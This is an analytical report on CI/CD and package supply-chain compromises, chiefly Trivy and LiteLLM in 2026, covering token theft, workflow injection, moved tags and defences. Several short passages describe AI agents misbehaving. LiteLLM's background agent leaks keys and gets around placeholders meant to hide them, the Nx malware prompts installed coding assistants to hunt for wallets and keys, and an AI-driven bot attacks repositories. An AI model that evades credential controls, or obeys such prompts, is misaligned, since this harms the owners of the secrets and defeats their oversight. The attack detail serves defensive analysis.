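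PyPI also proposed two changes. The first, which addresses the second wave, was to revoke tokens that a project had stopped using after its move to trusted publishing. In *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, Gooding (2024) reports that contributors wanted conditions, such as a minimum period without use, so that PyPI would not break projects that still needed their tokens. The other change was to warn maintainers who publish from a deployment environment but have not configured PyPI to require it. Investigators noticed this mistake at Ultralytics, but it played no part in the attack.

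Attestations were also rare. Gooding found them on the latest releases of 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages in December 2024, up from about 5% when attestations launched a month earlier. An installer that required them would have rejected most of these packages.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "trusted", which refers to trust between PyPI and the workflow. In a later blog post quoted by LWN, Woodruff argued that trusted publishing is only a form of authentication and cannot show that a package is safe. PyPI therefore avoids marking packages published this way with a green tick, which users could mistake for approval.

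### elementary-data, April 2026

Sixteen months later, script injection also led to a malicious release of elementary-data, a tool that data engineers use to monitor company databases for failed tests and unusual values. It has more than 1.1 million downloads a month, according to Snyk's *Malicious Release of elementary-data PyPI Package Steals Cloud Credentials from Data Engineers* (2026).

The elementary-data attack required only a comment, which a two-day-old GitHub account posted at 22:10 UTC on 24 April on a pull request that had been open since March. According to *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR* (Sharma, 2026), a workflow that handled comments inserted the text into a shell command, just as Ultralytics' action had done with the branch name, and the shell ran part of it. The workflow file set no limits on the job token, so the token had the repository's default of write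 access. GitHub had made read-only the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left older ones unchanged.

The attacker used the token to create a commit that added one malicious file and raised the version number. The commit was not on any branch, so it never went through a pull request or review. It looked official because the listed author was GitHub's automation account, the message copied the title of a genuine pull request, and GitHub displayed its "Verified" badge. The attacker then gave the commit a version tag and started the project's release workflow on that tag.

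The release workflow published version 0.23.3 on PyPI ten minutes after the comment. A container image followed four minutes later and took over the "latest" tag. Sharma considers this more consequential than the PyPI release, because many teams pin their Python package versions but download the newest container image.

Python processes the type of file that was added every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even if victims never imported the package. It collected cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also used any AWS credentials it found to download secrets from the victim's AWS account, according to Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP's Supply Chain Attacks*. A user reported the release at 06:18 the next morning. The release was available for almost eleven and a half hours, until 09:45, according to OSV's *Malicious code in elementary-data (PyPI)*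 (2026).

Trend Micro's statement that the project's CI pipeline signed the malicious package is doubtful if it means a PyPI attestation. PyPI's automatic attestations require trusted publishing, but Sharma's log of the upload shows a stored PyPI username and password. The "Verified" badge applied to the commit, not to the package.

Trusted publishing alone would not have prevented the malicious upload, although Snyk argued that it would have removed the opportunity because the attacker needed a long-lived secret to publish. The attacker did not have to steal the PyPI password, because the release workflow used it on the attacker's behalf. If that workflow had used trusted publishing, PyPI would have recognised the right repository and workflow file and accepted the upload. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* makes this point and recommends tying PyPI's registration to a deployment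 environment that requires a person's approval or accepts only certain branches. Either restriction would have held up a release from a commit that was not on any branch.

### What had changed in sixteen months

GitHub had restricted some of these attack routes. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* explains that, around the time of the Ultralytics attack, GitHub stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they had finished. Before that, a stolen cache credential worked for six hours. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in November 2025 GitHub also made pull_request_target always read its workflow file from the default branch. Neither change affected the elementary-data attacker, who started the workflow with a comment and did not use the cache. GitHub still inserted outsiders' text into commands without protection, and comments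 could still start workflows with full rights.

Trusted publishing had spread to about 45,000 projects by November 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). Python also had a new lock file format that can record a package's attestations. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that users of the format could notice when a new release lacks the expected attestation. This check would have helped against the last two malicious Ultralytics versions, but not the first two, which had the expected attestations. It also would not have helped against elementary-data if that package's earlier releases had no attestations.

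Better scanners were available too, but they only help when maintainers act on the results. Three weeks before the attack on elementary-data, Woodruff's scanner, zizmor, had flagged the vulnerable line in its workflow during a survey of Python projects. The scanner raised three warnings, and according to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

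The maintainers of elementary-data handled the aftermath better than Ultralytics had. Their replacement version was clean and appeared the same day.

The attackers' aims had also become more dangerous. Woodruff called Ultralytics "very lucky" that its attacker had installed only a miner, which people noticed because it slowed their machines. The elementary-data program ran briefly, sent out the data it had found and deleted most of its traces. The user who reported it had found hidden code in the release and recognised the style from an attack a month earlier on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

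## LiteLLM, March 2026: a security scanner as the way in

LiteLLM is an open-source library and server that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. A developer can switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one by changing the model name, and LiteLLM translates the requests and replies. It needs an API key for each provider, and the machines it runs on often also hold cloud and database credentials for the surrounding application.

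LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) on Mozilla.ai's blog. DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI and other AI frameworks install it as a dependency, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), which means that many users never chose it.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They gained upload access through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's CI pipeline ran to look for known vulnerabilities.

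### The open workflow in Trivy's repository

Aqua Security's open-source project Trivy had a workflow called "API Diff Check" that ran code from contributors' forks under the privileged pull_request_target trigger (SafeDep, *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise*, 2026). GitHub had warned about this mistake in 2021 and again in 2025, according to Okta (2026).

Shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request that altered a setup step in the workflow. It closed the pull request a minute later, but the workflow had already started. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026) reconstructs the theft from the deleted account's traces and concludes that the attacker probably had a personal access token within ten minutes. Boost Security's scanner had flagged the workflow on 29 November 2025.

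The token belonged to aqua-bot, Aqua Security's automation account. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) found it in at least 33 workflows across the organisation and inferred from its later use that it could write to several repositories. An insecure workflow in one repository had therefore exposed others.

### Whether hackerbot-claw came first

Many accounts begin with hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that used an AI agent to find and attack vulnerable workflows. Its campaign lasted about 37 hours and targeted at least eight repositories, including some from Microsoft and Datadog. StepSecurity (2026) reported that the bot stole Trivy's token on 28 February. SafeDep also attributed the 27 February pull request to the bot.

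Boost Security's evidence contradicts SafeDep on that point, showing that MegaGame10418 opened the pull request about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. One person may still have controlled both accounts, and a Trivy maintainer who looked at the audit logs thought so. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), Rami McCarthy of Wiz rejects the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy and quotes Aqua Security's later finding that the bot behaved differently from the other intruder.

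One piece of evidence still connects hackerbot-claw to the token. On 28 February, aqua-bot created branches named with the same pair of emoji that hackerbot-claw used in its pull requests. Proulx took this as proof that hackerbot-claw's operator was testing the stolen token. The operator could also have stolen it separately, since the same workflow was open to anyone. Either way, hackerbot-claw was probably not the first step, and the evidence that it led to the March attack is weak.

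### Replacing credentials one at a time

In the February intrusion, according to StepSecurity, the intruder made Trivy's repository private, deleted most of its releases and published a suspicious version of its code editor extension. Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials.

Proulx first wrote that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected this after Adnan Khan noticed that six scheduled runs in a row had failed in another Aqua repository, starting on 28 February, before the runs worked again on 1 March. That would happen if someone had revoked the old token before giving the workflow a new one.

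Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) concedes that the company did not fully replace its credentials, which left the attacker with some that worked. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), suggests that the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to read the new ones, because Aqua Security replaced its credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once.

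Suppose an organisation has two tokens, and each can start a workflow that reads the other. It replaces the first on Monday and the second on Wednesday. On Tuesday, an intruder with the old second token can read the new first one. Once both old tokens have been replaced, the intruder can still get in with the new first one. The organisation can avoid this by revoking every token before issuing new ones, but all its automation stops in the meantime.

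The record says only that this could have happened, and Proulx still listed the attacker's way back in as an open question in March.

### Trivy's tags, 19 March

More than 10,000 workflows referenced trivy-action, an action that runs Trivy. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, a companion action that installs the scanner.

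For each tag, the attackers took the action's newest code, replaced one script, and disguised the new commit by copying the author, dates and message of the commit the tag had pointed to before. The altered script collected credentials and then ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's own runners, it read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the job. GitHub hides secrets in its logs, but that did not protect secrets read from memory.

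The attackers also published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner itself, 0.69.4. They pushed a version tag that started Trivy's release workflow on a commit outside any branch. The workflow in that commit called GitHub's checkout action by a full commit hash, which looks like good security practice, but the hash belonged to a forged commit that was never part of the real action. The forged action downloaded altered source files, and Trivy's pipeline built and published them. Homebrew, a package manager that compiles Trivy from the source code in its repository, produced a clean copy because the altered files were never in the repository.

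Users who had pinned trivy-action to a safe commit were protected unless that commit dated from before April 2025. Until then, trivy-action did not pin setup-trivy, so even a safe commit could still fetch a malicious setup-trivy, according to the advisory copied in GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*.

According to the advisory, GitHub's immutable releases feature protected the one tag that the attackers did not move. Another possible reason, according to Aqua Security, is that this tag already pointed to the newest code and moving it might have attracted attention. GitHub's "Immutable" badge is poor evidence that a tag is safe. Aqua Security also found it next to the poisoned tags, perhaps because the attackers had published immutable releases after moving the tags.

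Aqua Security removed version 0.69.4 after about three hours and twenty minutes, but trivy-action remained dangerous until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers uploaded two more malicious Trivy images and made some of the company's internal repositories public, so they had regained access again. The Apache Software Foundation responded by disabling every action it had allowed because it came from a "verified creator", according to the foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident*.

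### From the scanner to LiteLLM's PyPI token

LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a CI service separate from GitHub Actions. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) reports that the pipeline installed Trivy from a Linux package manager without specifying a version. Snyk, in an account reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), instead blames the Trivy GitHub action. CloudSEK's account fits a CircleCI pipeline better. If it is right, the scan probably ran during the few hours when Trivy 0.69.4 was available, and the attackers had LiteLLM's credentials for more than four days before using them.

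LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, named three causes:

- **A shared environment.** All the pipeline's steps ran in one environment, so a compromised tool in one step could reach credentials meant for another.
- **Static credentials.** Long-lived credentials for PyPI and two container registries were in environment variables.
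- **An unpinned scanner.** The pipeline accepted whichever version of Trivy it was offered.

A program normally inherits the environment variables of the job that starts it. Trivy needed access to LiteLLM's code and dependencies, but not to a PyPI token. Any other compromised tool in that environment, such as a test library or code formatter, could also have read the token.

Pinning Trivy to the previous version would have stopped this attack, but it is the narrowest of the three remedies because it does not protect against a tool that is already malicious when the project adopts it. Publishing from a separate environment would have protected the token from every tool in the other steps. Short-lived credentials would have helped because of the delay, since a PyPI upload token issued through trusted publishing on 19 March would have expired long before the 24th.

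None of these weaknesses depends on GitHub. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) sorts the campaign's victims by CI system, listing 1,064 organisations under GitLab, 618 under GitHub Actions and 15 under CircleCI. SOCRadar's count from the same data puts GitHub slightly ahead of GitLab, so the ranking is uncertain, but in both counts most of the organisations used something other than GitHub Actions.

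Accounts also differ on how the malicious LiteLLM packages reached PyPI. CloudSEK wrote that LiteLLM's poisoned build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise traces the releases to an API token exposed through Trivy. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the conflict, CloudSEK replied that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. The theft and the upload were different stages, but that doesn't support CloudSEK's statement that the build published the packages. LiteLLM and PyPI were better placed to know, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch.

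### A file that runs whenever Python starts

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the module for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program imported that module. Someone who had installed that version as an unused dependency was probably safe.

Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file. Python looks for these files among its installed packages each time it starts. They mainly tell Python about extra folders that contain code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Developer tools use this to set themselves up before a program runs. An attacker can use it to run code in every Python program in that environment, including a test runner, a code formatter or pip itself. The elementary-data attackers used the same kind of file a month later.

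Both versions looked for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The code also read the environment variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Even after the package was deleted from PyPI, the startup file kept running on machines that already had it until someone removed it.

The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. It launched a new Python process to do its work, and that process read the same file and launched another. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that about 11,000 processes piled up on the computer of Callum McMahon, an engineer whose code editor had downloaded LiteLLM automatically through a plugin. McMahon noticed the machine "stuttering hard", according to InfoQ (2026), traced the problem to LiteLLM and reported it. If the file hadn't kept launching new processes, the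 attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Why the official Docker image was clean

LiteLLM also distributes its proxy server as a Docker image. The official image's build uses pinned dependencies and did not install either of the malicious PyPI packages, so people who ran it were safe. Anyone who built their own image that day with an unpinned LiteLLM was exposed.

Pinning was only part of the reason users of LiteLLM's container image were unaffected. They were also lucky that nobody replaced the official image. The credentials for publishing it were in the same environment as the PyPI token, so the attackers could probably have taken those too and replaced it.

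### Forty minutes, or longer

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which stops installers from downloading a project. An article reposted on longform.social cites an estimate of roughly two hours from the security company Sonatype, and Snyk estimates about three, with the quarantine at 13:38 UTC. BestHub and SOCRadar are closer to LiteLLM's figure. BestHub puts the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload, and SOCRadar puts it at about 11:19. The shorter figures are more credible because LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal. Given the disagreement, LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect is still sensible.

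BestHub counted 46,996 downloads in those 46 minutes. SOCRadar's own figures do not support its claim of "hundreds of thousands of automated installs". At 3.4 million downloads a day, an average 40 minutes would bring about 94,000, including downloads by people who had pinned an older version.

### The August estimates

In August 2026, CloudSEK announced that the campaign had potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 CI pipelines. Its report attributes the attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group whose name also appears in the malicious code. Several companies then published their own counts:

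| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | 434,000 | Files and thefts recorded by the attackers, with one file roughly equal to one job |
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | Organisations matched to those files |
| SOCRadar | 2,188 | Organisation records in the published data |
| Kurmi | 78,330 | Distinct secrets, from 2,186 organisations |
| Hudson Rock, cited by Vectra AI | 118,829 | Collections of data from runners that could be tied to a named domain |

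CloudSEK worked from files obtained from confidential sources, not from a survey of victims. It judged the files to be the attackers' logs and the data they had stolen. It told The Hacker News that it first assigned each file to an organisation using the identity details that CI systems give their jobs. As a check, it then worked out the owner again from the logs and withheld any result on which the two methods disagreed. It based high-confidence matches mainly on the runner's host identity and the email domains of people who had committed code. A repository owner's name was enough only for medium confidence.

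The figure of 434,000 "pipelines" is misleading. CloudSEK acknowledged to The Hacker News that the figure counts captured files and that duplicates had not been removed, so a pipeline that ran the malicious scanner fifty times could appear about fifty times. The published list has 2,242 runs but no secrets for Volkswagen. Another entry has 3,459 secrets from six files, which could come from a few long lists of variables.

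The count of organisations is more useful, but it mostly reflects the Trivy compromise, so headlines about a LiteLLM breach at 2,500 companies are wrong about the source. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) were already in the data before 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's tags. The other 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March, and some of those may also have come through Trivy.

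The true number of affected organisations could still be higher, because Hudson Rock found many files that contained sensitive secrets but no sign of their owner, and those owners cannot look themselves up in any list.

Most of the stolen secrets were the kinds any software company has. Kurmi counted 999 organisations with exposed session tokens, 480 with private keys, 320 with AWS keys and 157, or about 7%, with OpenAI keys. This breakdown suggests a general theft of CI credentials that also reached AI companies, though CloudSEK, which sells monitoring for AI systems, presented the campaign as an attack on AI infrastructure.

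A match in the data does not show that anyone used an organisation's credentials, but there are a few confirmed cases. The security company Checkmarx said that attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files there. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, said the LiteLLM versions had affected it. The European Union's cybersecurity team concluded that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 GB of compressed data. According to SOCRadar, Sophos found that at least one ransomware attack used credentials from the campaign. In July the FBI warned that more such attacks were likely. Police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP in August, according to ramimac.

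### LiteLLM's planned new pipeline

Three days after the attack, Dholakia and Jaff set out a plan to run LiteLLM's unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach a publishing credential. LiteLLM would move its PyPI uploads to GitHub Actions and use trusted publishing for them, and it would use short-lived tokens for uploads to GitHub's container registry.

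The team pinned its GitHub actions and began pinning its CircleCI dependencies. It also planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of outside packages. Even a one-day wait would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4, which Aqua Security withdrew within hours. A waiting period also delays security fixes, unless someone makes an exception for them. The team added Woodruff's scanner, zizmor, to catch unpinned dependencies and exposed credentials.

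LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from the new pipeline on 30 March and began signing its container images. The signatures let users detect an image that someone uploaded with a stolen registry credential. They would not expose a malicious image that LiteLLM's pipeline had built and signed, just as valid attestations did not expose the Ultralytics miner.

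## LiteLLM, October 2026: a hardened release process taken over

On 21 October 2026, less than seven months after LiteLLM introduced its new pipeline, an attacker used it to publish malware as LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI and in two container registries. The attacker acted through the GitHub accounts of people who were allowed to order a release, so this time they did not need to steal a publishing credential.

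### The defences in place

LiteLLM had carried out much of the plan Dholakia and Jaff set out in March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a pipeline with isolated tests, a separate repository for releases, and trusted publishing. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the release repository was private and that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

| Defence | Attack it guards against |
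|---|---|
| Private release repository, separate from the one for testing | A compromised test tool reaches the release credentials |
| Trusted publishing | Someone steals a long-lived PyPI token, as in March |
| Signed container images | Someone uploads a false image with a stolen registry login |
| Version tags that cannot move on container images | Someone replaces an image that people already use |
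| Protected branches | Someone changes the release workflow without a review |
| Approval by an account tied to one device | Someone orders a release with an engineer's stolen login |

Normally, an authorised engineer started each release and the device-bound account approved it. Dholakia listed build provenance, a record that lets users verify where a release came from, only as a later step.

### A key that stayed valid for 136 days

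LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis on 23 October. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attack began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source system the company uses to run AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

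Overwriting the commit could not undo the leak. Anyone who knows the hash of an overwritten commit can usually still open it on GitHub, and outsiders copy public activity as it happens, as GitGuardian's archive did in the Ultralytics case. Revoking the key would have prevented anyone from using a copy of it.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent platform and took a GitHub CLI OAuth token, the credential that GitHub's command-line program receives when a user logs in. The platform used the token to let agents open pull requests. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation rather than a separate service account, and LiteLLM had not limited the token's permissions. According to the analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the attacker gained "owner-level access to all repositories".

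At about 22:11 UTC the same day, the attacker added commits to throwaway branches in two LiteLLM repositories. The commits started workflows that sent out the GitHub CLI tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The workflows could presumably read the tokens because LiteLLM had stored them as secrets. The researchers at PyTorch had obtained secrets through a new branch in much the same way.

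The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. LiteLLM's timeline shows no further activity until 21 October, when the stolen tokens still worked.

### One person with two approvals

LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule at the start of that week so that it could temporarily release more often and deliver bug fixes for older versions. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, and the device-bound account no longer had to take part.

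Requiring two people protects against one careless engineer or one stolen account, but by then the attacker had three people's tokens and needed only two. Khan and Stawinski had seen a similar weakness in PyTorch's use of bots to approve changes.

Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the attacker overrode the branch protection and changed the release workflow to take its source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

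| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| About 13:51 | The affected tags are no longer available from GitHub's registry |
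| 14:20 | The last Docker Hub tags are gone or point to clean images |

An outsider therefore noticed the compromise within 27 minutes of the first upload, much sooner than anyone noticed the malicious releases of Ultralytics or elementary-data. But the package stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes, 77 of them after Machluf's report, and some container images remained available for more than two and a half hours. It was early morning in US Pacific time, which LiteLLM used in its first notice.

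The tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to the bad image. A rule against moving version tags does not cover these, because projects deliberately move them to each new release. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* now advises against using `latest` in production and describes the other two as deprecated.

### Seven wheels and 49,000 downloads

The security company Socket found seven malicious builds on PyPI, for macOS, Linux and Windows, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). LiteLLM's pipeline built all seven from the false source, so the attacker did not have to prepare a separate release for each system. In June, LiteLLM had begun moving parts of its software to Rust, a compiled language, which may explain why it needed wheels for particular systems.

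As in one of the March versions, the malicious code ran whenever Python started. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM warns against running pip first when cleaning up an affected machine, because that would start the malware again.

Wiz put the number of downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a similar figure for March, 46,996, although the October version was available for more than twice as long. Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week would mean about 237,000 in an average 104 minutes, so roughly a fifth of downloads may have been of the malicious version. The same calculation for March gives about 45%. Since both attacks took place on weekdays at similar hours, the lower share may mean that more users have pinned LiteLLM or adopted a waiting period since March. The estimate is rough because the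 download figures come from different sources.

The Vanguard USA also cites a report in The Record, a security news site, that the attack probably hit tens of thousands of users. The download count does not confirm this estimate, because it includes repeat downloads and excludes everyone who used the container images.

### The explanation that LiteLLM withdrew

On the evening of the attack, LiteLLM gave a different explanation of how it had lost the tokens. It had found an unexpected user account on an internal LiteLLM server reachable from the internet. The company believed the attacker had entered that server, perhaps through a recently patched vulnerability, and taken the tokens from its logs. LiteLLM had observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub CLI token in a response, and a LiteLLM server might then save that response.

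Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this version. Two days later LiteLLM replaced it with the root-cause analysis, but kept the old text online as a record and warned that parts of it were wrong or incomplete. The later account is more credible because LiteLLM wrote it after completing its investigation and could trace the attacker's actions from the leaked key onward.

If a team had relied only on the first explanation when cleaning up after such an attack, it would have patched the server and cleared its logs, but the leaked master key might still have worked. Credentials in logs are still a danger, and in March LiteLLM had reported a separate fault that could write API keys from users' requests into its logs.

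### What an owner's token could override

The root-cause analysis suggests that the security controls were not independent, although LiteLLM wrote on 21 October that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token gave access to the private release repository, led to the engineers' tokens and let the attacker override the branch protection. Each defence might have stopped an attacker with an ordinary engineer's stolen login, but all of them relied on an owner's login staying secure.

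The approval rule was the only defence that LiteLLM had weakened itself. Under the old rule, tokens stolen from two engineers would not have been enough. The attacker had owner access for eleven days but used it for a release only in the week the rule changed. This suggests the rule had been an obstacle, although there is no direct evidence that the attacker was waiting for the change.

However, restoring the old rule would not fully solve the problem, because people with enough rights can often change or bypass such rules. By default, GitHub lets a repository's administrators bypass the approvals on a deployment environment. If LiteLLM used that feature with its default setting, an owner's token could have removed the need for the office device too. LiteLLM could also have required approval from a logged-in browser session, as GitHub does for the suspicious runs it holds.

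Trusted publishing and image signing worked as designed, because LiteLLM's real release workflow published the files. LiteLLM kept its releases in a separate repository, and the publishing identity belongs to that repository and does not establish where the source code came from. The attacker could therefore change the source without changing anything that PyPI checked. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release.

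Trusted publishing did improve on the old arrangement in one way, by leaving the attacker no permanent PyPI token to use after LiteLLM regained control of its GitHub organisation. The Ultralytics attacker had used such a token in the second wave. LiteLLM also found that all earlier versions were safe.

### The wrong name in the build record

The most useful evidence was in the container image's build record, which named Berri-AI/litellm as the source. Outsiders could still read this record even though the attacker had deleted the workflow's logs. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have caught it immediately.

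Such a check has to run somewhere the attacker cannot edit. If LiteLLM had placed it in the release workflow, the attacker could have deleted it while making the other changes. A user's deployment system could make the comparison instead and reject the image before running it. That would protect only users who had set up the check in advance.

An owner could also have put the malicious code in the real repository, and the build record would then have named the right source. But that repository is public, so other developers might have noticed the code. IT-Administrator reports that the official source tag for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean. The attacker used a lookalike repository, which kept the code away from the people watching the real project but left the wrong source name in the build record.

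LiteLLM could have had earlier warnings from its own systems. The attacker finished overriding the branch protection and changing the workflow at least half an hour before the first upload, and GitHub records such overrides in an organisation's audit log. An immediate alert to someone who could halt releases might have prevented publication. The deleted workflow runs on 10 October were an even earlier sign. Neither event led LiteLLM to stop the release, and the first discovery in its timeline is Machluf's report.

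### New signatures and fewer stored credentials

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and tells users to trust signatures from the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. To verify an older image, users therefore need to know when LiteLLM published it as well as whether its signature is valid.

Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed images without a stored key, so an intruder can no longer copy the key and use it elsewhere. Instead, each release run receives a short-lived Sigstore certificate that identifies LiteLLM's release workflow and its main branch. But, as at Ultralytics, someone who controlled the release workflow could still have obtained valid signatures if the workflow ran from that branch.

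LiteLLM also said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. That addresses the original mistake more directly than the new signatures do. LiteLLM (2026) announced changes to its release schedule on 2 November, and late that month it said Trail of Bits had helped harden its software, with fixes still to come. The schedule matters for security because the company had relaxed its approval rule to release faster.

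### Coding agents with broad tokens

Much of this attack could have happened to any software company. Developers accidentally publish keys, and teams forget to revoke them. Trivy's automation account, which had nothing to do with AI agents, also had a token with access to several repositories. The lookalike repository and stolen approvals would have worked just as well against a web framework.

Coding agents did give LiteLLM a reason to keep such a powerful token on a server. An engineer can log in when needed, but an agent that works in the background needs a credential available at all times. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, described their agent in *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog* on 27 May, the day the master key leaked. It took engineering tasks from a queue and opened pull requests. After three weeks, it had 43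 open and 160 closed pull requests in LiteLLM's main repository.

They had already found that the agent leaked keys into commits and chat messages. They first hid the real keys behind placeholders, but the agent got around this and obtained them. They then restricted each credential to one destination, so a GitHub token could be sent only to GitHub. They had also tried giving the agent access through MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, but found direct API keys more reliable.

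Dholakia and Jaffer called this "scoping" a credential, but scope can mean either where the agent can send a token or what the token permits. A token that an agent can send only to GitHub may still let its holder read every private repository there, change the release workflow and override branch protection. It is unclear whether the deployment the attacker entered had the destination rule. Even if it did, the rule would not have limited the owner's token once the attacker had extracted it.

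A token limited to pull requests and changes to selected branches would have been much safer but not harmless, since the PyTorch researchers obtained secrets just by changing a script on a branch. For a public repository, an agent could instead have its own account without write access and open pull requests from a fork, as outside contributors do. GitHub would then withhold the project's secrets from the agent's ordinary pull request runs. Maintainers would have to approve more runs, which would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

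AI companies also hold credentials that attackers can quickly put to use. The malware searched for several coding agents' login files and for the model providers' keys that LiteLLM servers store in their databases. The Vanguard USA reported that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could reach. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's cloud accounts at the owners' expense.

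## Campaigns that hit machine learning and ordinary repositories alike

Stolen AI keys are worth money, but attackers may find them by chance while stealing credentials from pipelines of every kind. Several campaigns between March 2025 and November 2026 hit machine learning projects along with web tools, a game engine and a database driver. These campaigns give some idea of how attackers choose their targets.

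### tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025

In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change affects so that a workflow can skip irrelevant tests. About 23,000 repositories used it. The attackers moved its version tags to a malicious commit, as others did to Trivy's action a year later. The new code read secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the workflow's log. Anyone with a GitHub account can read the logs of a public repository, so the attackers needed no server to receive the secrets, and other criminals could collect them too.

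The figure of 23,000 includes all users of the action, whether or not the attack affected them. A project lost nothing if it had pinned the action to a safe commit or its workflow did not run while the tags were compromised. The security company Endor Labs found leaked secrets in 218 repositories.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks concluded that the attackers first targeted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, through agentkit, its open-source toolkit for giving AI agents a cryptocurrency wallet. The attackers probably chose agentkit more for Coinbase's money than for its connection to AI. They then moved the tags to widen the attack, without selecting particular targets.

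### Nx, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with millions of weekly downloads, on npm, the main package index for JavaScript. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) traces the attack to the privileged trigger pull_request_target. GitHub had explained the danger of this trigger more than four years before the attack. One of Nx's workflows inserted the pull request's title into a shell command, much as Ultralytics' action did with the branch name. The attackers used that workflow's permissions to start a second workflow, which held the npm publishing token.

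Nx's maintainers had already removed the faulty workflow from their main branch, but it remained on an old branch, and a pull request targeting that branch still triggered it. In November 2025, GitHub announced a change to pull_request_target that blocked this route when it took effect on 8 December.

The Nx malware looked for AI coding assistants on victims' machines and prompted any it found to search for wallets and keys. Nx serves mainly web developers, and nothing suggests that the attackers were targeting machine learning projects in particular.

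### Mini Shai-Hulud, spring 2026

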